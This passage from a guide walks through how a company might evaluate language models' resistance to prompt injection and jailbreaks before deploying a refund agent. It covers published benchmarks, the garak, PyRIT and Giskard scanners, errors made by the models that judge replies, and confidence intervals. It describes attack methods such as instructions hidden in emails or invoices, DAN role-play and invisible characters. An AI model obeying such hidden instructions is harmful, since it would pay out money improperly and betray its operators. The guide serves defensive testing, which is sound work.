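Of these, Anthropic's tests of tool use are probably the most relevant to an agent that issues refunds. OpenAI's connector test might also resemble the insurer's agent if the connectors include email, but it used only known attacks. Cisco's study of hosted models recommends a more useful form of disclosure, in which every model release includes attack success rates broken down by type of attack. A buyer could then look up the results for the attacks it cares about.

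A missing test is not evidence that a model is weak. Google had published no injection results for Gemini 3.x, yet two Gemini 4 models later did best on Gray Swan's benchmark. Gemini may have improved between generations, or Gemini 3.x may already have been doing well without Google reporting it. An insurer considering a model with no published result should ask the provider for one, and plan to test the model more thoroughly if the provider doesn't answer.

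Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released newer models than those in this table. The insurer needs figures for the configuration it would run, because a developer may protect its own browser product with a classifier that API customers do not get.

### Reasons to discount a good score

A model may score well because its developer has already seen the attacks. Timm and colleagues adapted public jailbreaks instead of copying them, because they expected providers to have patched their models against the exact wording of well-known ones. Such patches are useful, since real attackers copy those prompts too. But as with any published benchmark, the score can rise without the model getting better at resisting new prompts.

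FAR.AI's own test will face the same problem. FAR.AI gave developers an unredacted report before publication so that they could correct errors and improve their safeguards. This was responsible, but it means that scores may improve next year partly because developers have prepared for this year's attacks.

Testers can respond by keeping some prompts private. FAR.AI held some attacks back, and Scale Labs uses both public and private prompts for its FORTRESS leaderboard, which supplies one part of the Artificial Analysis index. If a model resists the public prompts much better than equally difficult private ones, its developer has probably trained on the public set. However, outsiders cannot check whether private prompts are sensible, and the provider of a hosted model receives every prompt during the test and could keep them unless its terms prevent this.

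Some safety scores may also reflect a model's general ability more than its safeguards. In 2024, Ren and colleagues argued in *Safetywashing* that scores on many safety benchmarks correlate closely with general capability. If the models that do best at mathematics also do best on a safety test, a buyer may learn little from the safety score that it could not have guessed from the maths score. A developer could then present a general gain in capability as progress on safety.

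Later evidence suggests that this does not apply equally to every kind of test. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, Davies reports that models' capability accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in their resistance to jailbreaks (R² = 0.097). Testers eventually broke every system, but the time they needed rose from ten minutes to seven hours for some models over six months, which Davies credits to engineering work on safeguards. FAR.AI's comparison of two Grok versions also gives little reason to trust a model just because it is newer. Grok 4.5 had none of the ten universal jailbreaks for biological requests that expert guidance had found on Grok 4.3, but random search found more jailbreaks overall on Grok 4.5 than on Grok 4.3.

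Davies was discussing jailbreaks that work across many harmful requests, whereas Ren and colleagues looked at a wide range of safety benchmarks, so both findings can be true. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found serious technical and conceptual problems. It recommends better probabilistic measures and a clearer link between what a benchmark measures and the risk it is meant to represent. In the meantime, a buyer can compare each candidate with others of similar ability. Artificial Analysis makes this easier by plotting its Safety Index against its measure of intelligence.

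Many testers also have a commercial interest in the results. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers model developers evaluations that they can cite in their model cards, so some of the companies in Gray Swan's public ranking are potential customers. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also co-wrote a paper with Gray Swan's researchers on a public prompt injection competition (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Such collaboration gives testers access and expertise, but also a reason to stay on good terms with the companies they rank.

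Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations independently and controls the findings. The results offer some evidence for this, since Gray Swan developed 12 of the tracker's benchmarks with Nvidia but still published an injection result that ranked an Nvidia model last.

Nvidia also has a role in the Safety Index. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) reports that the two companies wrote the risk taxonomy that Artificial Analysis uses. The taxonomy is part of a suite of tools that also includes tests and further training to fix the weaknesses the tests reveal. The suite could help developers make safer models, but it could also help them raise their scores on the risks Nvidia and Microsoft chose to list without much change on other risks.

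FAR.AI is a non-profit, but it can still have conflicts of interest because it also does red-teaming for leading AI companies. A tester can help by publishing a conflict-of-interest policy that states who paid for each test, whether developers saw the results early and whether they could change anything. FAR.AI partly does this by disclosing in its report that companies saw it before release and could suggest factual corrections.

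Agreement between testers with different funders and methods is better evidence than a policy. Grok models did badly in FAR.AI's test, in 0DIN's rankings and in Cisco's study with reasoning turned off. The versions differed, but three unrelated testers are unlikely to have all been unfair to the same developer. The evidence on OpenAI's models is less clear. GPT-5.4 was near the top of 0DIN's list of vulnerable models, but FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.5.

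### Choosing what to test

The insurer now looks up its three candidates, along with a fourth, model D, that a supplier has suggested. C and D both have open weights. On a public injection benchmark that allows 15 attempts, attackers succeed against A in 3 percent of cases, B in 6 percent, C in 40 percent and D in 90 percent. The benchmark tested C and D without filters. (These figures are invented.)

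The difference between A and B is too small to act on. It could come from chance, from their providers' filters or from a setting that the insurer would not use. C and D both look far too weak for an agent that can pay out money. But the insurer could put a filter in front of either, so the insurer works out how good that filter would have to be.

If attempts are independent, D's 90 percent success rate within 15 attempts means each attempt has about a 14 percent chance of success. To keep the rate within ten attempts to 5 percent, the insurer needs to get that chance down to about 0.5 percent, so the filter would have to stop roughly 96 percent of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. For C, each attempt has about a 3.4 percent chance, and the filter would have to stop roughly 85 percent. The insurer thinks the filter may be able to stop 85 percent but probably not 96 percent, so it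 drops D and keeps C. This calculation is rough, but D would still look bad if the estimates were off by quite a lot.

Published results also help the insurer decide which attacks to try. Kolter warns that attackers increasingly use long passages resembling code, which models mistake for genuine instructions. The insurer can hide some of its test instructions in that kind of text, perhaps inside an attached invoice. It may also benefit from combining techniques, since the combinations FAR.AI's red-teamer used became universal jailbreaks far more often than random ones did.

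The insurer may not need an expert to find each model's weak points. On Grok and Gemini, Timm and colleagues found that random and expert attacks tended to succeed in the same fields, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across ten model-field pairs. The expert attacks worked more often, but mostly exploited weaknesses that random attacks had already revealed. If the same holds for injection, the insurer can start with an automated scan of A, B and C, then have its red-teamers focus on the places where the scan succeeds.

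## Scanning the candidates and checking the scanner's verdicts

The insurer first scans A, B and C with the open-source scanner garak. It is free and lets users add their own attacks, but it changes quickly. *Garak Assess*, a page by the consultancy Rubinlake, lists new versions in May, August and September 2026, and by 16 October garak's online manual covered a development version, 0.17.2. The insurer therefore uses one version for all three candidates.

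### How garak works

garak has four main kinds of component. The generator, despite its name, is the connection to whatever is under attack, which can be a hosted model, a model on the user's own machine or a finished chatbot. A probe sends prompts designed to expose one kind of weakness. A detector reads the replies and decides whether the attack worked, so it is garak's judge. Buffs are optional and change the prompts before garak sends them, for example by paraphrasing them or putting them into lower case.

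Suppose the insurer writes a probe containing 500 emails that try to obtain improper refunds. garak sends the first email to model A as many times as the user specified and saves each reply. The detector scores each reply between 0 and 1, and by default garak counts a score above 0.5 as a successful attack. An evaluator then turns these verdicts into pass and fail counts for that probe and detector, as garak's *Key Concepts and Classes* explains.

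Some detectors check a simple fact. One probe tries to make the model recommend software packages that do not exist, and its detector looks up each package in a public directory. Other detectors search for particular words. Attacks in the DAN family tell the model to play a character who can "do anything now", and Derczynski and colleagues describe a detector that looks for phrases such as "successfully jailbroken" in the reply. This detector will miss harmful replies that don't contain those phrases. garak also uses trained classifiers to detect outputs such as toxic language. Safety CLI's *What's Changed*, a copy of some of garak's release notes, lists a newer detector that uses a language model to give the verdict.

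By default, garak uses the detectors recommended for each probe. garak's *Managing it* describes a second mode that runs every chosen detector on every chosen probe. This mode would be a poor choice for the insurer, because a detector for offensive language would pass nearly every reply about refunds and lower the overall success rate.

### Scanners that write their own attacks

*Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (2024), by Brokman, Hofman and colleagues at Fujitsu Research, compares garak with three other scanners. Meta's CyberSecEval mostly tests whether a model writes insecure or malicious code. The other two, Microsoft's PyRIT and a tool from the company Giskard, rely much more on language models to write the attacks and judge the replies.

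With PyRIT, the user gives an attacking model a goal, such as obtaining code for a keylogger (a program that secretly records what someone types). The attacking model writes a prompt, the target replies, and another model judges the reply. The attacking model can keep trying until the judge reports a success or it reaches a limit. The judge's mistakes therefore affect the attack as well as the score. If the judge wrongly reports a success, the conversation ends early and counts as a success, while a missed success gives the attacking model more turns.

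Giskard starts with the user's description of the application. In some of its tests, one model turns the description into a list of safety requirements, a second writes attacks to make the application break them, and a third checks the replies. The insurer could describe its refund agent and get attacks about refunds, which garak's general set of attacks does not include.

A scanner like this may write different attacks for each candidate, so if A does better than B, A may have faced easier attacks. The insurer can avoid this by generating the attacks once and sending the same ones to every candidate. It should generate them against a fourth model, because attacks refined on A would probably work better on A than on the others. These fixed attacks don't adapt to the target's replies, so the insurer needs a separate test for persistent attackers.

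The choice of scanner can also change the ranking. Brokman and colleagues ran all four scanners on the same four models, and the reported jailbreak success rates on GPT-4o ranged from about 8 percent with Giskard to 55 percent with garak. Giskard's jailbreaks worked 57 percent of the time on Cohere's Command R and 18 percent on Mistral Small, which makes Mistral look much safer. With PyRIT, the order was reversed, at 8 percent for Command R and 30 percent for Mistral. Both results could be correct, because the scanners used different prompts and judges.

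### Setting up the insurer's scan

By default, garak runs all its probes, including attempts to make a model write malware, repeat its training data or finish a slur. The insurer leaves most of these out because its threat model concerns refunds and customer records. It keeps the prompt injection probes and one that alters text with invisible or lookalike characters, which an attacker could easily put in an email. The insurer's own 500 emails will make up most of the scan.

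The default settings do not suit this test either. garak's core configuration has a placeholder for a system prompt, which the insurer has to replace with the refund agent's real instructions. The configuration also turns on "lite" mode, which runs only the faster versions of probes, according to NVIDIA's *Configuration Schema*. Lite mode is useful for setting up a scan, but the insurer turns it off for the real one.

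garak's default is five replies per prompt in the configuration file but ten on the project's download page. The insurer sets ten itself, because its threat model allows ten attempts. garak calculates a figure called hit@k, which estimates the share of prompts that would succeed at least once in k attempts. If every prompt works on one reply in five, hit@1 is 20 percent and hit@5 is 100 percent. garak cannot estimate hit@10 from five replies. Even with ten, the figure describes someone who sends the same email ten times, and real attackers may change the wording.

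Before testing the candidates, the insurer can check its detectors on two dummy targets that come with garak. One repeats whatever it receives. If a detector counts those replies as successful attacks, it will probably also count a reply that quotes a hidden instruction in order to reject it. The other always returns an empty reply. According to garak's project page, an empty reply fails any test that requires an answer, such as one that expects the model to correct a false claim, so a model that crashed could look vulnerable.

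The insurer then alternates between the candidates, running one batch of emails at a time, so that an outage or a provider's update doesn't affect only one candidate's results. It keeps garak's full report file, which records every prompt, reply and verdict, because garak's shorter log of successful attacks omits any that the detector missed.

### Errors, blocks and empty replies

A failed attack can mean that the model refused, that it answered the customer and ignored the hidden instruction, or that the provider's filter blocked the email. The insurer records these outcomes separately because it wants the agent to answer honest customers, and because a provider can change its filter. A timeout or network error is a separate case because the insurer can't tell from it how the model would have replied.

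Scanners report errors differently. garak's *Reporting* explains that the total excludes replies garak cannot score. Palo Alto Networks' *AI Red Teaming using Attack Library Report* describes a commercial scanner that also excludes requests that end in errors. The example in Strands Agents' *Reading the report* marks errors with their own symbol in the results table.

Leaving out errors is reasonable if they happen at random, but they may not. Suppose model C times out on 60 of the 500 emails because the insurer's server is slow, and attacks succeed on 44 of the other 440. The rate is 10 percent of the scored emails or 8.8 percent of all those sent. If the longest emails caused the timeouts, and those emails also hide the most elaborate attacks, both figures could be too low. The insurer should fix the server and run those 60 emails again. (These figures are invented.)

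### garak's grades and relative scores

garak reports success rates and also compares a model with a reference group of other models. According to garak's *Calibration*, its developers look for recent models of various sizes, with no more than two from the same provider, and prefer open weights because these are easier to test. For each probe and detector, garak calculates a Z-score by subtracting the group's average pass rate from the model's pass rate (the share of replies that show no successful attack) and dividing by the group's standard deviation. A score of +1 means the model's pass rate was one standard deviation above the group's average.

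A model can have a good Z-score and still fail often. If the reference models pass 30 percent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points, a model that passes 45 percent of the time has a Z-score of +1.5. garak's documentation describes any score over +1 as "much better than average", but attacks still succeed on that model 55 percent of the time.

garak limits this problem by grading both the pass rate and the Z-score from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), and using the lower grade. It can also combine the grades into one number. garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* sets out the steps: garak takes the harmonic mean of the grades in each of the two most important tiers of probes, and gives the first tier twice the weight of the second. A harmonic mean falls sharply when one grade is very low.

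Suppose the first tier has three results, and one model gets grades of 5, 5 and 1 while another gets 3 on all three. The harmonic means are about 2.1 and 3. If both models get 4 throughout the second tier, their final scores are 2.8 and 3.3, so the second model wins. This ranking may suit a company that cares equally about all three weaknesses. But if the first model got its 1 for writing malware, and the insurer only needs an agent that resists injections, the insurer would prefer the first model.

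garak's developers are blunt about people who rely on this number without reading the full results: "Do not do this, do not let other people do this." They add that the score is only comparable between runs with the same version and configuration, and that a model's score will most likely get worse with later versions of garak. The program prints a checksum with each score to help users spot runs that they shouldn't compare.

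The insurer has little use for the combined score or the reference group, because it can compare the three candidates directly on each probe. It does have to check whether high or low is better for each figure, because garak's summary gives some results as pass rates, where higher is better, and hit@k as an attack success rate, where higher is worse.

### When one family of probes decides the ranking

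An attack success rate pooled across all prompts isn't neutral, because it gives the most weight to whichever family of probes has the most prompts. Brokman and colleagues' results for garak show how much this can matter.

| Family of attacks | Prompts | Success rate, LLaMA 3 8B | Success rate, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 802 | 39% | 55% |
| Gradient-based | 41 | 36% | 50% |
| Context and continuation | 2,852 | 21% | 11% |
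| Code generation | 252 | 45.8% | 65% |
| All prompts together | 3,947 | 26.4% | 23.8% |
| Plain average of the four families | | 35.5% | 45.3% |

(The last two rows are calculated from the others. Gradient-based attacks use a model's internal calculations to find text that makes it misbehave.)

GPT-4o looks slightly safer when every prompt counts equally, although attacks succeeded more often on it in three of the four families. It comes out ahead because the fourth family, context and continuation, makes up 72 percent of the prompts. That family includes prompts that invite a model to continue offensive text, which is a minor worry for a company whose agent pays refunds.

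LLaMA looks clearly safer in a plain average of the families. But this average gives 41 gradient-based prompts as much influence as 2,852 others, and there is no good reason for that either. The weights should come from the threat model. A buyer who cared only about jailbreaks would prefer LLaMA (39 percent, against 55 percent for GPT-4o), and one who cared mostly about offensive continuations would prefer GPT-4o.

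garak's current configuration has a soft cap of 256 prompts per probe, which should make the imbalance smaller. It does not remove it, because a family with ten probes could still send 2,560 prompts while a family with one sent 256. Some of garak's summaries also count each reply once for every detector that scored it, so a probe with three detectors gets three times the weight. The insurer reports each attacker goal separately and combines them using the mix it estimated from its fraud files.

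### How often scanners get the verdict wrong

Brokman and colleagues labelled 1,045 attacks and replies by hand to check the scanners' verdicts. All four scanners made mistakes. garak's worst error rate in detecting successful attacks was 37 percent. PyRIT and Giskard, which mostly used language models as judges, were more reliable on average.

Many of the errors came from simple rules. One scanner treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal, so it passed a reply in which the model said it was willing to write unethical content. One of garak's detectors looked for a name followed by a colon, so it missed a successful attack in which the model left out the colon.

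Language models made other kinds of mistakes when judging replies. In one case, the attacker asked for two answers, a normal one and a jailbroken one. The target refused in the first and gave harmful advice in the second, but the judge rated the whole reply safe because it contained a refusal. In another, Giskard marked a good refusal as a failure because it didn't offer a way to report problems, a requirement Giskard had made up.

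These results are from 2024, and the garak version tested was 0.9. The real error rates may have been higher, because Brokman and colleagues left out ambiguous replies, which a judge is most likely to get wrong.

garak's developers have since begun to measure their detectors against labelled replies. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* explains that they rank detectors by F1, which combines recall (the share of real successes a detector catches) with precision (the share of its reported successes that are real). This is a clear improvement, but they have not tested every detector, and some of the labels come from language models, which may make the same mistakes as the detectors.

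The top category, "Excellent", starts just above an F1 of 0.8. A detector with recall and precision of 0.81 would qualify even though it would miss 19 percent of real successes. FAR.AI's judge missed a slightly larger share in July 2026, so errors of this size still occur in careful work.

A detector's precision can also be much higher on a test set than in use. Suppose half the replies in the test set are real successes, and the detector has a recall and a precision of 0.9. It then wrongly flags 10 percent of failed attacks as successes. If attacks on the insurer's model succeed only 6 percent of the time, the detector will correctly flag 5.4 percent of all replies and wrongly flag 9.4 percent, so nearly two-thirds of the successes it reports will be false.

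### Correcting for the judge's errors

A judge that makes the same errors on every candidate will usually leave the ranking unchanged, but errors can differ between models. In the comparison by Brokman and colleagues, garak's margin of error for context and continuation attacks was 26.4 percent on Command R and 13.2 percent on GPT-4o. Chouldechova and colleagues cite another study in which two judges, one rule-based and one using GPT-4, often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely made this mistake with other models. They also cite evidence that language models favour their own output, so the insurer should avoid using A or B as the judge.

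Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of these errors when each case has one attempt. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of real successes that the judge catches. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of failed attacks that it miscounts as successes. The judge's reported successes are the real ones it catches plus the failures it miscounts, so:

expected reported rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

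The formula explains the gap between the measured rates in the earlier example, where both systems had a true rate of 50 percent. A TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 could produce the first system's measured rate of 60 percent (0.45 + 0.15). A TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 could produce the second's rate of 46 percent (0.38 + 0.08). The judge is 80 percent accurate on both systems, so its overall accuracy isn't enough to tell whether a comparison is fair.

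The insurer has the same problem in its first scan. To save time, it has not connected a refund tool, so the models only write what they would do. A language model then judges whether each reply grants an improper refund. Model A often quotes the hidden instruction while explaining why it is refusing, and the judge sometimes mistakes this for agreement. Model B sometimes grants a refund in vague language that the judge misses.

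On the first reply to each of the 500 emails, the judge reports a success rate of 9.6 percent for A and 9.0 percent for B. Its TPR is 0.90 on A and 0.80 on B, and its FPR is 0.045 on A and 0.02 on B. (These figures are invented.) The insurer can rearrange the formula to estimate the true rates:

true rate = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For A, this is (0.096 − 0.045) / (0.90 − 0.045), or about 6.0 percent. For B, it is (0.09 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02), or about 9.0 percent. B looked slightly safer before the correction, but A looks safer after it.

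| Out of 500 emails (rounded) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 30 | 45 |
| Real successes the judge catches | 27 | 36 |
| Failed attacks it miscounts as successes | 21 | 9 |
| Successes it reports | 48 | 45 |

B's reported rate is almost exactly right, but only because the judge's nine misses and nine false alarms cancel out. For A, the judge made far more false alarms than misses. When attacks rarely succeed, the FPR usually matters more than the TPR because it applies to many more replies.

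False alarms matter even more over several attempts. Suppose no attack works on a model, but the judge raises a false alarm on 4.5 percent of replies. If these errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten replies is 1 − 0.955^10, or about 37 percent. With a 5 percent limit, the insurer would reject a model that had never failed. In practice, the judge may repeat the same mistake on the same email, which would lower this figure. The insurer should still have a person check every reported success before applying the limit.

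### Estimating the error rates by hand

The insurer does not know the judge's error rates in advance and needs to estimate them separately for each candidate. garak's published metrics can help with planning. They include "pass recall", the share of failed attacks that a detector correctly passes. The FPR is 1 minus pass recall. But the detector may do better or worse on replies about refunds.

The simplest way to check the judge is to have people label a random sample of each candidate's replies and compare their labels with the judge's. The labellers shouldn't see which model wrote a reply or what the judge decided. It also helps to have two people label some of the same replies, because if they often disagree, the definition of success needs revising.

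A small sample gives a poor correction. If the insurer labels 100 of A's replies, it can expect only about six real successes, too few to tell a TPR of 0.80 from one of 0.90. The FPR is easier to estimate but still uncertain. If the judge wrongly counts 9 of 200 failed attacks as successes, the estimated FPR is 4.5 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 2.4 to 8.3 percent. Even if the TPR were known to be exactly 0.90, that interval would put A's corrected rate anywhere from about 1.6 to 8.2 percent. If the estimated FPR is higher than the reported rate, the formula gives a negative rate.

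The insurer can get a more precise estimate from the same amount of labelling by labelling every reply that the judge called a success, plus a random sample of the others. For A, the judge reported 48 successes, of which 27 are real. Suppose the insurer also labels 150 of the other 452 replies and finds one success that the judge missed. This suggests about three missed successes among all 452, for a total of 30 out of 500, or 6 percent. The confidence interval for the missed successes runs from almost none to about 16, so the interval for the total rate is roughly 5.4 to 8.7 percent. The estimate is more precise because people have checked every reported success, so only the number of missed successes is uncertain.

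For B, the insurer labels the 45 reported successes and finds that 36 are real. It then labels 150 of the other 455 replies and finds three missed successes. The estimated success rate is 9 percent, with a range of roughly 7.6 to 12.4 percent. The correction makes A more likely to be the better choice, but this is still uncertain because A's and B's ranges overlap a little and don't account for chance in how each model replied to these 500 emails.

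Checking only some of the verdicts can introduce a new bias. Palo Alto Networks' *Reports* describes a feature that lets users override the judge's verdicts and recalculate the success rate. If the insurer's staff used a similar feature to remove false alarms for A but didn't check B as carefully, A's rate would fall relative to B's even if the judge had made the same mistakes on both.

At 30 seconds per reply, one person could label a candidate's 500 first replies in just over four hours, so the insurer may not need to estimate anything. Labelling all ten replies to every email would take about 42 hours per candidate, so sampling makes more sense in that case. If the insurer connected a dummy refund tool, a simple rule could act as the judge, which would save most of this work.

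## Telling a real difference from chance

The insurer has people check all 500 first replies from each model. Attacks succeed on 30 of the emails against A (6 percent) and 45 against B (9 percent), which confirms the corrected estimates. (These figures are invented, like the insurer's other results below.) A looks better, but these 500 emails are only a sample of what attackers might write, and B might do better on another 500.

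The standard advice on this problem comes from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) by Miller, a researcher at Anthropic. The paper treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger, imaginary set. A model's score on the test then estimates its score on the whole set, and ordinary statistics can show how far off that estimate might be.

### The margin around one rate

In Cisco's study of hosted models, 2.19 percent of 2,006 single-prompt attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5. The standard error measures how much a rate like this typically varies from one sample to the next:

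standard error = √(rate × (1 − rate) / number of cases)

The standard error here is 0.33 percentage points. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives a margin of about 0.6 points either way, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1.6 to 2.8 percent. If Cisco drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95 percent of those intervals would contain the true rate.

The same attacks succeeded 2.74 percent of the time against GPT-5.4, which is 0.55 points higher. If the two samples were unrelated, the margin of error on the difference would be about 0.96 points, so we can't tell from these totals which model is more resistant. Cisco chose its prompts deliberately and included many that tend to succeed, so this margin applies only to similar prompts. Real attackers may send a different mix.

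Readers of published results should check what any "±" refers to. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, a blog post, points out that many charts don't label which kind of error bars they show. Someone who mistook Cisco's standard error of 0.33 points for a 95 percent margin would think the result was about twice as precise as it is. The post adds that only 16 percent of 445 benchmark papers ran any statistical test.

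Miller's formula works well for large tests, but it can fail when there are few cases or few successes. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of small tests with known true rates. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true rate 95 percent of the time did so only 92.5 percent of the time. When a model gets every question right, or every question wrong, the formula gives a margin of zero, as if the result were certain. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which common statistics software can calculate, or a Bayesian interval.

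This could change the insurer's decision. Its limit of four failures in 200 cases comes from an exact calculation of the upper bound. With the simple formula, a model with five or even six failures would also pass.

### Comparing two models on the same cases

A and B received the same 500 emails, so the insurer can compare them one email at a time.

| | B resisted | B failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
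| A resisted | 445 | 25 | 470 |
| A failed | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 455 | 45 | 500 |

Suppose the insurer ignores the pairing and treats 30 out of 500 and 45 out of 500 as results from unrelated samples. A standard test then gives a p-value of about 0.07, meaning that if the models were equally vulnerable, a gap at least this large would turn up about 7 percent of the time. That is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the insurer has not established a difference.

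The exact McNemar test uses only the 35 emails on which one model failed and the other did not. If the models were equally vulnerable, A and B would be equally likely to be the one that failed on each of these emails. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 25 to 10, in either direction, would then be about 1.7 percent (p ≈ 0.017), so the difference is fairly clear on this test.

Pairing helps because the models tend to fail on the same emails. If their failures were unrelated, both would fail on only about three of the 500, but in fact both failed on 20. A sample that happens to include more difficult emails will therefore raise both rates, and much of the effect cancels out when the insurer subtracts one from the other. Miller gives the formula:

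variance of the difference = variance of A's rate + variance of B's rate − 2 × their covariance

The variance is the square of the standard error, and the covariance is positive when the two rates tend to rise and fall together. For A and B, the last term halves the variance, as doubling the number of emails would. The 95 percent interval for the difference is −0.3 to 6.3 points without that term and 0.7 to 5.3 points with it.

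Miller calls this a "free" reduction, but it requires both models' results on each case. Someone who has only two totals from a leaderboard cannot get it, even if both models faced the same attacks.

A manager may want to know how likely it is that A is really better. Bowyer and colleagues point out that a Bayesian analysis can give this probability, which a p-value does not. If the insurer starts with no view about which model will fail more often when their results differ, the 25-to-10 split gives a probability of about 99 percent that A is less vulnerable to emails like these.

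### When test cases resemble each other

These calculations assume that the 500 emails are independent. Suppose the insurer's testers wrote 50 templates and made ten variants of each by changing the names, amounts and phrasing. If one variant works on B, others probably will too, so the ten variants provide less evidence than ten unrelated emails would.

A figure called the design effect estimates how much less. If the correlation between variants of the same template is 0.2, then:

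design effect = 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.8

The 500 emails then give about as much information as 179 independent ones (500 / 2.8). The interval for the difference between A and B widens to −0.9 to 6.9 points, and the p-value rises to about 0.13. A may still be better, but the test no longer establishes it. The McNemar p-value of 0.017 does not apply because the 35 disagreements are no longer independent.

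This calculation has to use the correlation in the *difference* between the models' results, which may be lower than the correlation in either model's failures. It also assumes that every template has the same number of variants and the same correlation, and that the templates are independent. If one person wrote all 50 templates, they may not be independent, because they may share the same few ideas. The value of 0.2 is only an example, but any correlation above about 0.08 would make the difference no longer statistically significant at the usual threshold.

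To account for the correlation without guessing its size, the insurer can take each template and subtract the number of variants A failed from the number B failed. The spread of these 50 differences shows how uncertain their average is. When every template has the same number of variants, this is essentially Miller's "clustered" standard error. Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered intervals were still too narrow in small tests, and that only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups was reliable at every test size they tried.

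Clustering can greatly increase the standard error in real tests. For DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one, so the questions gave only as much information as about 1,000 independent ones. On another reading test, RACE-H, the increase was only 10 percent. In a summary of the paper, Anthropic warns that researchers who ignore clustering may detect a difference that does not exist.

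Cisco's results may have this problem too. Its 6,986 multi-turn attacks took place in 1,456 conversations, nearly five in each, but it calculated its margins of error as if the attacks were independent. If the results of attacks in the same conversation have a correlation of 0.2, the margins should be about a third wider.

The best remedy is to write more templates. If the insurer doubled the variants to 20 per template, its 1,000 emails would be equivalent to only about 208 independent ones. With 100 templates and five variants of each, 500 emails would be equivalent to about 278.

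### When no attack succeeds

Suppose a model resists all 300 attacks in a test. If its true failure rate were 1 percent, the chance of no failures in 300 independent cases would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9 percent. A higher failure rate would make that result even less likely, so the upper 95 percent bound on the rate is about 1 percent. When a test has no failures, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives approximately this bound. To lower it to 0.1 percent, the insurer would need about 3,000 cases without a failure.

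The cases must again be independent. If the 300 attacks were ten variants each of 30 templates, with a correlation of 0.2 between outcomes within a template, they would give about as much information as 107 independent cases, and the bound would be roughly 2.8 percent. The bound also covers only attacks drawn in the same way. 300 failed attempts to claim a refund in English are little evidence of how the model would handle attempts in Polish or instructions hidden in an invoice.

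The same approximation gives the 0.3 percent bound for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had no universal jailbreaks among FAR.AI's 1,000 random attacks. Timm and colleagues use Wilson intervals, which put the upper limit at about 0.4 percent. Grok 4.5 had 63 universal jailbreaks, for an interval of about 5.0 to 8.0 percent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had 18, for an interval of about 1.1 to 2.8 percent. These intervals do not overlap, so chance in which attacks FAR.AI drew probably doesn't explain the differences.

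The 0.3 percent bound applies to the pool as a whole. Timm and colleagues spread the random attacks evenly over 23 basic strategies, or about 43 attacks per strategy. If none of a strategy's 43 attacks succeeds, the upper bound on its success rate is about 7 percent, so one strategy could still have a much higher success rate than the average.

None of the 500 expert-guided attacks was a universal jailbreak on Claude or GPT either, but they can't be added to the 1,000 random attacks to claim a bound of 3/1,500, or 0.2 percent. One red-teamer chose them, using combinations that tended to work, so they are not a random sample from the same pool. On Grok, 77 percent of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3 percent of the random ones. Combining the two sets gives about 30 percent, a figure that depends mostly on FAR.AI's decision to run twice as many random attacks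 as expert ones.

The expert's failure to break Claude and GPT is still good evidence. In some ways it is more impressive than the random result, because the expert's attacks were much more effective on the other models. But it doesn't give a numerical bound on what a different expert would achieve. FAR.AI says in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that its result for these two models is "not a certificate of safety".

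### Running the same test again

A model can give different replies to the same email, so A might fail more or fewer than 30 times if the insurer repeated the test. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* lists several causes, including the random choice of words, small differences in how hardware performs calculations, changes in the test environment and the judging procedure.

How much a second run would differ depends on how consistently A responds to each email. If the same 30 emails always work and the others never do, A will fail 30 times in every run. If each email has a 6 percent chance of working, the number of failures will usually be between about 20 and 40.

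Collecting several replies per email reduces this second kind of uncertainty. If every email has the same 6 percent chance of working, averaging ten replies to each cuts the standard error of A's rate from about 1.1 points to 0.3. If the same 30 emails always work and the others never do, the standard error stays at 1.1 points, because the only uncertainty is about which emails the insurer happened to write. Most tests fall between these extremes. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer varies evenly across questions from 0 to 100 percent, two replies per question reduce the variance by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of replies can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

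Ten replies to each of 500 emails are therefore not 5,000 independent cases, so the insurer should average the ten replies for each email and calculate the standard error from the 500 averages. The mean of these averages estimates how often a single attempt works, not how often an attacker succeeds at least once in ten attempts.

Lowering the temperature makes replies more consistent, but Miller advises against doing this to reduce noise. He imagines a true-or-false test on which a model's chance of answering correctly varies evenly from question to question, between one-third and 100 percent. Its average score is 67 percent. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, and the score rises to 75 percent, but that score comes from a configuration the buyer won't use.

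### Many models and many categories

With three models and eight types of attack, the insurer could make 24 pairwise comparisons. If all the models were equally good and the comparisons were independent, the chance that at least one would have a p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95^24, or about 71 percent. A leaderboard of 15 models has 105 pairs, even without splitting the results by type of attack.

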